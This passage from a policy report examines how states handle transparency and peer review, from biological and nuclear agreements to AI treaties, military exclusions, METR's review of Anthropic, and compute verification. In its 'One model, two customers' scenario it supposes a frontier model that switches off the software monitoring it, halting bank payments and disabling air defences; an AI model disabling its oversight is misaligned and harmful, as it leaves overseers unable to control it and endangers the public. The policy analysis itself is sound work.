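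South Africa, a far weaker state, also belonged to the convention while it ran a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in the 1980s and early 1990s. Its programme was much smaller, but other members' scrutiny did not uncover it either. These cases show that a government does not have to be a great power to ignore a review when reviewers cannot check its answers, though two cases are too few to show whether powerful states cheat more often.

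From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that might have closed the gap by requiring fuller declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The protocol involved a particularly severe trade-off between transparency and security. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheat, because a small weapons laboratory looks much like a legitimate one, but might learn about American biodefence and companies' trade secrets.

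In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including tests of a model germ bomb, and had left them out of its declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. The government said the work was defensive and legal. That may have been true, but other members of the convention had no way to check it, and they would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Iran.

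That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year and never adopted a final declaration. Decisions needed consensus, so any member could have stopped the talks. CBW Events (2025) notes that without an objection they could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted. But a protocol without the United States would have been much less useful than one without a small state, and in that respect power mattered as well as secrecy.

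### Volunteers for peer review

France tried a more modest approach in December 2013, when it invited foreign experts to Paris to examine how it carried out the Biological Weapons Convention. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands held a joint exercise in 2015, and Morocco held its own in 2017. The host decides what to show, so an exercise cannot prove that a country has no hidden laboratory. It can still reveal weak laws or poor security, and it lets officials from different countries learn from one another.

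Except for Georgia, the countries that volunteered were not the ones whose rivals suspected them most. Russia had accused an American-funded laboratory near Tbilisi of secret weapons work, and in November 2018 Georgia opened it to international experts. Russia declined its invitation, which suggests that Moscow found the accusation more useful than an answer. CBW Events reports that governments disagree more broadly over such voluntary measures, which some see as a distraction from negotiating binding verification.

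### Military openness in Europe

European states agreed to reveal much more about ordinary armed forces. Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photographed whatever was below. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice before arriving. The host could inspect the equipment and put its own officers on board. The photographs were detailed enough to tell a tank from a lorry, but less detailed than those from the best spy satellites, and any member could buy copies. Each state had to accept a quota of flights and could make no more than it accepted. Members completed over 1,500 flights.

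The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It complained that Russia had limited observation flights over Kaliningrad and near Russia's border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and had refused a flight over a military exercise in 2019. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get assurances that America's allies would not share their photographs with the United States. Both countries could still watch each other by satellite, but most smaller members had no comparable satellites and stayed in the treaty.

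In the Vienna Document, a political agreement dating from 1990, each OSCE member promises to supply yearly information on its forces, major weapons and military budget. Under the 2011 version, a state gives 42 days' notice of an exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, invites observers to one involving at least 13,000, and accepts up to three inspections a year.

Russia found ways around these thresholds. It held large exercises at short notice, which the rules exempted from advance warning. In 2017 Russia and Belarus said their Zapad exercise involved 12,700 troops, just under the level that required observers, while Western governments believed the number was far higher. The rules allowed only three inspections a year, too few to settle such a dispute in a country as large as Russia.

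In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. It has since stopped supplying its yearly military information. The procedure failed because Russia valued the invasion more than its neighbours' confidence, not because the build-up was secret. Commercial satellites had photographed the troops for months, and Washington had published warnings of an attack.

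### Nuclear power stations as a contrast

Great powers accept regular peer review of civilian nuclear power. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, after the Chernobyl disaster, and all five recognised nuclear powers belong to it. Every three years, each member is supposed to report on its power stations, its safety laws and its regulator. The other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention sets no penalty for a poor record. Russia still took part in the review of March 2023, a year after its troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

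The convention covers only civil nuclear power stations on land. This limit made it possible to include great powers, because a government can discuss a cooling system without helping an enemy. Operators also want to learn from one another's mistakes, since an accident in one country can turn the public against reactors everywhere. Serious failures are also hard to hide. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident.

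In exchange, the convention leaves out submarine reactors, weapons factories and the reactors that make plutonium for bombs. It would not have applied to two of the worst nuclear accidents before Chernobyl, at Mayak in the Soviet Union and Windscale in Britain, both in 1957, because they happened at plants serving weapons programmes.

A great power may accept questions about its reactors and still refuse an expensive new obligation, even when no military secrets are at stake. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed members to bring old reactors closer to the standard for new ones. The United States opposed it over cost and procedure, and in 2015 members settled for a non-binding declaration.

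### Equal terms and evidence that others can check

| Arrangement | What states reveal | Whether all give the same | Whether others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT reports | Policy, plus any figures a nuclear power chooses to give | No | Very little |
| New START | Long-range missiles and bombers | Yes | Yes, by inspection and satellite |
| Biological declarations | Laboratories, biodefence and vaccine plants | Same forms, uneven answers | No |
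| Biological peer reviews | What the host offers | No, only volunteers | Only what the host shows |
| Open Skies | Territory seen from the air | Yes, by quota | Yes |
| Vienna Document | Forces, budgets and large exercises | On paper | Partly |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Safety of civil power stations | Yes | Partly |

The New START and Open Skies treaties made great powers reveal the most about their forces. Both set nearly equal terms for the United States and Russia and let each check what the other did. Neither treaty kept both countries participating once relations collapsed. Good treaty design can therefore overcome much of the secrecy, but governments need some other reason to stay.

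Smaller powers also guard military secrets. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so none of them sends the reports that the five recognised nuclear powers do. India and Pakistan do belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, so, like the great powers, they let other governments question them about their power stations but not their weapons. Smaller powers differ from great powers more in what they gain from openness. When a treaty like Open Skies ends, a country without spy satellites loses its best view of a neighbour's army, while the United States loses very little.

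## What AI agreements leave out on military and national security grounds

Like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, most AI agreements between governments cover only civilian uses. Military and civilian uses are harder to separate for AI than for reactors, because an army and a bank can run the same AI model, whereas a submarine and a power station have separate reactors. An agreement that excludes military uses therefore leaves out part of what the model does. Hardly any of these agreements provide for peer review, even of the civilian uses they cover.

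### The civilian agreements

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the strictest of them, because it is binding law and regulators can fine companies that break it. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI and human rights is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States signed it under President Biden. A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion matters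 for frontier AI because companies often work with their most capable models for months before releasing them. The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute, which dates from 1949.

In August 2025 the UN set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess research on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss how to govern it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) says both are "limited to the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this limit in successive drafts. One draft only mentioned that an earlier agreement on digital cooperation had concerned the non-military domain. The next added that the resolution did not cover military AI, and the final text extended the limit to any later work by the panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

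In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD has run a reporting framework for it since February 2025. Companies voluntarily answer questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them or examining any government's record.

Governments have also issued declarations at AI summits in Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). At Seoul, 16 companies promised to be open about how they handle severe risks, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris text, and Britain complained that it dealt too little with national security. 86 countries, including the United States and China, supported the New Delhi declaration, but it contained no concrete commitments, according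 to Daily Sabah (2026).

The newest text is the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted in November 2026. In the version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" from their frontier model evaluations.

| Instrument | What falls outside | Who decides | Review of states |
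|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systems "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes | Member states, with some control by the EU's court | None; regulators supervise companies |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | National security, defence and most research before release | In practice, each state | Reports to a conference of the parties |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Military AI | Not specified | None; scientific summaries and discussion |
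| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | Whatever a company leaves out of its answers | Each company | None |
| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | No common rule | Each signatory | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | "Sensitive" evaluation findings | Not specified; probably whoever holds the findings | None |

Only the Council of Europe's convention comes close to peer review. Each state must report within two years of joining, and the conference of the parties can make recommendations about how to apply the treaty. But the report covers only what the state has done about the public bodies and companies within the treaty's scope, so a government does not have to list the activities it has left out.

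Activities that the convention excludes on national security grounds must respect international law, including human rights, but the convention gives no outside body the job of checking. A UN treaty body could still ask about such activities under its own treaty, as two did about the CIA's prisons.

### Excluding a user, a purpose or whatever a state names

Some agreements base an exclusion on who the user is. The main treaty on pollution from ships, for example, exempts warships. Warships are easy to identify, so this rule is easy to apply, but a similar rule for AI would produce odd results. It would exempt an army's payroll software but not a private contractor's system for choosing targets. None of the agreements in the table bases its exclusion on the user, and the EU's exclusion expressly applies to any type of entity, public or private.

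The EU AI Act excludes AI systems based on their purpose, and only if they are exclusively for military, defence or national security use. According to Recital 24, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, the Act still covers a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system if the police later start using it. A ministry that buys a dual-purpose system may use it for defence without following the Act, but the seller has to comply.

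An agreement can also let each state decide for itself what counts as a national security matter, and the Council of Europe's convention comes close to doing so. It refers to a state's own "national security interests" without defining them, and leaves the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security exemption a blanket one, because the official commentary extends it to every activity that concerns national security, whoever carries it out. A government could use the exemption for a company's surveillance software as well as for a spy agency's.

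EU members have less freedom to do this. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains that when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches, the EU's Court of Justice can review the measure even if its aim is national security. A system that an intelligence service builds and runs without involving any company would be outside the court's review. Data protection law covers some of these systems. Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog that few AI systems avoid that law entirely, since most process personal data, but it also has a national security exclusion.

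The court has the same authority over Germany as over Malta. Neither the United States nor China answers to any comparable court, so when either says a model is a security matter, no outsider can overrule that claim. This freedom from review is an advantage of power, but small states outside the EU also have it.

### Agreements meant for military AI

Military AI has separate agreements, and none of them includes a review of what a government has done. The UN's military resolutions leave out civilian AI, just as its civilian resolution leaves out military AI. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a 2024 resolution, "does not cover" civilian AI. Each set of talks therefore covers only some uses of a model that serves both an army and the public. A second military resolution, in 2025, led only to a three-day informal exchange, scheduled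 for June 2026.

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to release appropriate information about what they have done, but each state decides what is appropriate. The final version leaves out a commitment, included in an early version, to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

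The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in the same year, but support for the summits' texts has fallen. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's text, including the United States and China, and more than 60 endorsed the second, including the United States but not China. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither signed. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45 countries. Russia is not on it, but Britain, France and Pakistan are, so having nuclear weapons is not in itself an obstacle. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which delegates said that tension between Washington and its European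 allies had made some countries hesitant to sign.

The REAIM text they declined was undemanding and entirely voluntary. It recommends that states share information about their policies, oversight and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security", and explore visits to one another's facilities under the same condition. It has no standard forms for sharing this information, though even the yearly biological weapons declarations, which nobody checks, have them.

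The United States and China did make one promise directly to each other. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this. Verification would be extremely difficult because inspectors would have to examine the systems through which a president orders a nuclear strike, and few inspections would put a country's security at greater risk.

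A government can promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons without revealing anything about its command systems, so secrecy doesn't explain why nuclear-armed states avoid making the promise more widely. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS thinks these states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea behaved like the five recognised nuclear powers, so possession of the weapons predicts the vote better than great-power status does.

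Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval, have also moved slowly. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but in November 2026 governments agreed only to work on rules by 2028, without firmly committing to restrict the weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition.

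### One model, two customers

Suppose a company's tests show that its frontier model can break into well-defended computer networks. The company then releases the model in Europe and sells it to banks and a defence ministry. The ministry's country belongs to the EU and has accepted the Council of Europe's convention, the Paris Call and the REAIM text. The ministry trains its copy further on classified data, removes some safeguards and uses it to propose targets for air strikes. Later the model unexpectedly switches off the software that monitors it, which stops payments at a bank and, a week afterwards, disables part of the ministry's air defences.

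| Instrument | Company's tests | Failure at the bank | Failure at the ministry | Choice of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the model is on the market | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Only through national rules | Only through national rules | No | No |
| UN panel | If research on them is available | If research on it is available | No | No |
| G7 framework | In general terms, if the company takes part | Only if the company mentions it | Only if the company mentions it | No |
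| Paris Call | The "non-sensitive" findings | Encourages sharing | No exclusion, but no duty to report | No |
| REAIM 2026 | Recommends testing of military systems | No | Recommends that states have ways to report incidents | Recommends legal review and human judgement |

The EU Act reaches furthest, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If the bank's failure revealed a fault in the underlying model, the company would have to address it, and the ministry might benefit from the repair. But regulators would not learn through the Act that the ministry had removed safeguards, or that the same fault had weakened the country's air defences. The REAIM text covers those matters, but only through recommendations that the ministry applies to itself.

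Outsiders could still learn something about military capability from the civilian tests. A rival who reads that the commercial model can break into well-defended networks knows that the ministry has bought a tool with at least that ability. Excluding the army therefore does not protect all its secrets, and a government may decide that the civilian test results are sensitive too. It could also avoid most of the Act by ordering a model exclusively for defence. The company's tests would then fall outside the law, even if the model were nearly identical to one that banks could buy.

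### How Washington and Beijing treat frontier AI

The United States has begun to treat civilian AI models as security assets. An executive order of June 2026 created what it called a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. However, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI, a competitor, limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

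Outsiders know little about how this system works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A foreign reviewer asking how the United States checks frontier models would therefore be requesting information the government withholds from its own public. Although the products are commercial and many of their users are office workers, the evidence is as hard to get as it would be for a military programme. The secrecy also weakens the domestic pressure that Simmons describes, because American campaigners can't hold officials to test standards they have never seen.

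The United States does cooperate with friendly governments, mainly to protect AI technology. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed in November to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China.

China took a similar view of AI much earlier. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a strategic technology and set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for the use of AI in military command, war-gaming and defence equipment. In 2020 China began requiring companies to get permission to export several AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to users.

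Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a model that only the army uses. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not the assessments. A reviewer in Geneva would find it about as hard to learn what Chinese officials had discovered about a model as what American officials had.

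These policies affect power as well as secrecy. Most states have no frontier developer to protect and would gain information from any review. The United States and China would supply most of that information, so they have more to lose from openness and less need of other countries' findings.

### Who stayed out of the Paris Call

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion on 9 November but did not join. Stanciuc counted six governments among the signatories, but the Dutch ministry's list has nine: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, though Google and Meta did not, so some of the leading American developers accepted commitments that their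 government did not.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) describes "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as urgent, but its commitments are looser. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and governments recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents. The signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration does not exclude military AI, but a government can still withhold a finding by treating it as sensitive.

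Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such oversight would go well beyond the UN's current panel, which may only summarise research, not prescribe policy.

### Whether the exclusions are worth it

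Supporters of the exclusions say governments would not sign without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as the usual kind, "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". The EU had little choice, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Recital 24 also argues that defence should be excluded because international law is the better framework for regulating the use of force. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a government should tolerate more inspection if reviewers stay away from its military sites.

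There is no direct way to test this, but the REAIM summits offer a rough comparison because they address military AI. Their texts are voluntary and contain many national security conditions, yet both leading powers have stopped endorsing them. A binding treaty that covered armies would presumably have attracted even fewer countries.

The objection to these exclusions is that they remove what other governments most need to know. A rival government worries more about whether an army has connected a model to weapons than about how a bank uses it. The exclusions can also expand. Vogiatzoglou sees national security and ordinary public security merging, both in institutions and in official language. A government that can describe policing or border control as national security can exempt more of its activities from an agreement without amending it. This is especially easy with frontier AI because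 the abilities that make a model valuable to a software company, such as finding flaws in code, also make it useful to a spy agency.

Excluding military uses does not guarantee agreement either. In late November 2026 a UN committee considered a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The draft was co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua and left out military uses, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union had objected. Fifteen months earlier, the resolution on the scientific panel, which had a similar exclusion, had passed without a vote. Governments were now divided over how large a part the UN should play in AI at all, and excluding military uses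 did not resolve that disagreement.

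## Ways to design a review that leading AI states would still feel

Britain wants governments to agree on four "guardrails" for AI. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), it will put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. An agreement on guardrails would need a way to check whether its members keep it. Some designs address the power of leading states by making a review harder to stop or by attaching greater consequences to ignoring it. Others address secrecy by letting a government give stronger proof that it is complying while revealing less.

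### A procedure that no single state can stop

One way to limit a great power's influence over a review is to give governments no vote on it. The date is fixed in advance, the review goes ahead whether or not the state attends, and the reviewers publish what they find. The World Trade Organization (WTO) already reviews trade policies on a fixed schedule. It reviews the four largest traders, including the United States and China, every three years, and most others every five or seven. An AI body could decide how often it reviews each country based on that country's share of the world's AI computing power.

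Rights groups have asked the Human Rights Council to review the United States in its absence. The UN's treaty committees already review absent states. The Committee against Torture, for example, examined Nicaragua in 2022 without a Nicaraguan delegation. A fixed procedure would also have made China's lobbying in Geneva less effective, because governments would have had no vote to cast.

If the state stays away, however, the reviewers lose its evidence, which would be a serious loss in a review of AI. They could still read the country's laws, test the models its companies sell and count the staff of its testing body, but they would learn very little about models that companies use only internally or about military uses of AI. A fixed procedure therefore makes it harder for a powerful state to block a review, but does little to reveal what the state and its companies keep secret.

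The leading states would also have to accept the rules at the start. Governments kept a veto over the reviews of nuclear and biological weapons and would probably want one here. Willing states could begin without the United States and China, but a report on China from a group of American allies would look to many Chinese readers like the criticism that backfired in Gruffydd-Jones's surveys.

### Penalties, and who could impose them

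*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for penalties. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose AI regulation met minimum standards, while national regulators supervised the companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The design borrows from FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

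It eases the secrecy problem because foreign inspectors would mainly examine a regulator and would not need to handle the models. It also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues think that military arms control is desirable but will come more slowly, and that civilian rules could be a testing ground for it.

Sanctions often break down because each country would rather let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified states would lose its own certificate.

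That rule should work against a small outsider but could fail against a dominant supplier, because the club can discipline a state only if its members need one another more than they need that state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member buys AI goods worth 100 a year, 5 from a small uncertified country and 95 from other members. It will drop the small country to keep the 95. If instead 70 come from an uncertified United States and 30 from other members, it does better to give up its certificate and keep the 70.

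American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory largely from South Korea. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory cut off American AI developers. But all three rely on American military protection, and their companies would lose some of their best customers.

China has shown that it can put pressure on the United States, but not that it can make Washington give in. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, which many high-technology industries need. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent, and within about a month both governments had suspended their newest measures. Since China got only a truce, a review body backed by middle-sized states could expect to achieve less.

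The United States restricts advanced chips that China wants, which seems to make China easier to penalise. But Washington has its own strategic reasons for the restrictions, so they would give China a reason to submit to review only if Washington offered to relax them in return. The Soviet Union at Vienna and Russia under FATF both changed their behaviour when their critics had something they wanted and were willing to grant it.

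Trager and colleagues answer part of this by proposing to start with a small group and expand it. Access to a large common market might well bring in countries that are still building an AI industry, but it is much less likely to sway the two that already lead.

### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

A review can also give outsiders access to secret evidence and publish only their conclusions, as Carnegie and Carson recommend for intelligence. The fullest trial of this approach in frontier AI took place at a company, not a government. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

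Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work required the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it, which includes training metrics, the computing power used in each kind of training, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

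METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review in which Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

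| Question | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times |
| How fast are scores rising on a combined index of benchmarks? | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Perhaps 80 per cent, by METR's own judgement |
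| How fast are the underlying algorithms improving? | Nothing; Anthropic redacted the estimates |
| What might slow progress down, and what does Anthropic forecast? | A general conclusion, without the details |
| How does Anthropic divide computing power between capabilities and safety? | Nothing; Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion |

METR could still contradict Anthropic in public. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders could not have known how much the public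 wording left out without the private report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing expected progress rather than its current models' performance. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced Anthropic, though the company had its own data and might have reached that view anyway.

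Anthropic redacted more when reviewers had more access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked for METR on weaker terms and saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. In May, METR (2026) had also published its view that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In this commercial version of the transparency-security trade-off, Anthropic allowed harsh judgements but removed evidence once the reviewers had seen something that competitors could use.

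METR also has a weakness that a reviewer of governments would share. Bot Mutiny reports that METR warned it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), writing for the company, refused on 4 December, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish evidence doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that will hold it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

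An agreement between governments could fix the review's questions before it begins, so that nobody can drop one halfway, and give a few cleared officials from other member states access to the full report. The reviewers would publish their conclusions and note which ones rest on secret evidence. The public would still have to take those conclusions on trust, but the governments whose cooperation the reviewed state wants could see more, and the state may care more about their opinion.

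Finding a reviewer would be harder than writing the terms. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes how four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all let METR test internal models, received private reports and approved which non-public evidence was released. But all four are American, as is METR, and it is difficult to think of an organisation that both Washington and Beijing would trust in the same way.

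### Reviewing companies through national law

Anthropic chose to admit METR and is free to refuse a reviewer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined a month earlier to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. The British government could do little about this because the testing is voluntary.

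National laws can make some of this compulsory, as the EU's AI Act already does. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state keeps those summaries out of public records. This covers some of what METR covered, without depending on an invitation.

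Companies are easier to penalise than great powers. A developer that wants European customers has to obey European law, wherever it is based. Simmons's argument about domestic pressure also applies to such laws. Neither penalties on companies nor domestic pressure requires the United States or China to submit to a foreign reviewer.

A great power can still retaliate on its companies' behalf. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American firms. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The European Union is large enough to resist some of this pressure, but a smaller country that fined an American developer would take a bigger risk.

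The laws also differ too much to work together as an international review. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions' laws address similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea define which models they cover by a numerical threshold on a property of the model itself. A company could therefore have to submit a full report in one country and nothing in another. Trager's certification scheme would narrow these differences by setting a common minimum.

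A more basic limit of company laws is that they reveal what developers do but not what governments do with the technology. They also suit the United States better than China, where independent courts and campaigners could not act on the findings.

### An exchange between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could instead review each other, as Washington and Moscow did under New START. Each would show the other the same kinds of evidence, and either could stop if the other stopped. This design needs no outside penalty, because a country that stopped sharing could lose access to the other's evidence. It also avoids public criticism from a rival, the kind of criticism Terman expects to do the least good.

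The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. In Venice that September, a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China called for research into methods that would let states verify one another's AI safety claims.

Equal terms are hard to define when one side is more advanced. If one country trains better models with the same chips, a visitor learns more from an hour in its laboratory than from an hour in the other's. Washington and Moscow at least had roughly equal arsenals when they began such exchanges. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public to avoid helping its competitors, and a government would have a stronger reason to withhold such evidence from a military rival.

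The exchange could start with subjects both sides can discuss without giving away much. Each could explain how it protects models from theft, who must approve a release and how officials learn of a serious incident. The INF negotiators also made progress by asking for less. But neither side would learn from such a narrow exchange whether the other is secretly training a dangerous model. Any quarrel over Taiwan or trade could also disrupt it, as the war in Ukraine disrupted New START.

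### Checking computations without seeing the model

Technical verification is meant to change the trade-off itself. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) list what such tools would need to establish, including where chips are, what kind of work they are doing and whether an audit examined the model a company actually uses. They caution that many of these tools are hypothetical.

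One method, which Yonadav Shavit described in 2023, works roughly like a tax audit. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and produces a long series of intermediate versions. The developer records the run and hands over a digital fingerprint of the record, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change to them. Inspectors then pick short segments of the run at random and repeat them on sealed machines. If the results match the record, the record of those segments is accurate. The inspectors could be limited to learning whether the results match.

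A small sample can be enough. If a false record misdescribes a share c of the segments and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, inspectors who repeat 300 have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, but they need to repeat about 3,000 for the same chance if only 0.1 per cent are false. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such checks raise the chance of detection while revealing little more to a rival.

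The method checks only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore recommends several overlapping safeguards, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

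A state can also suspect that a verification feature designed by the other side is a way to spy on it or switch off its computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China contained hidden controls, after American legislators proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that they did.

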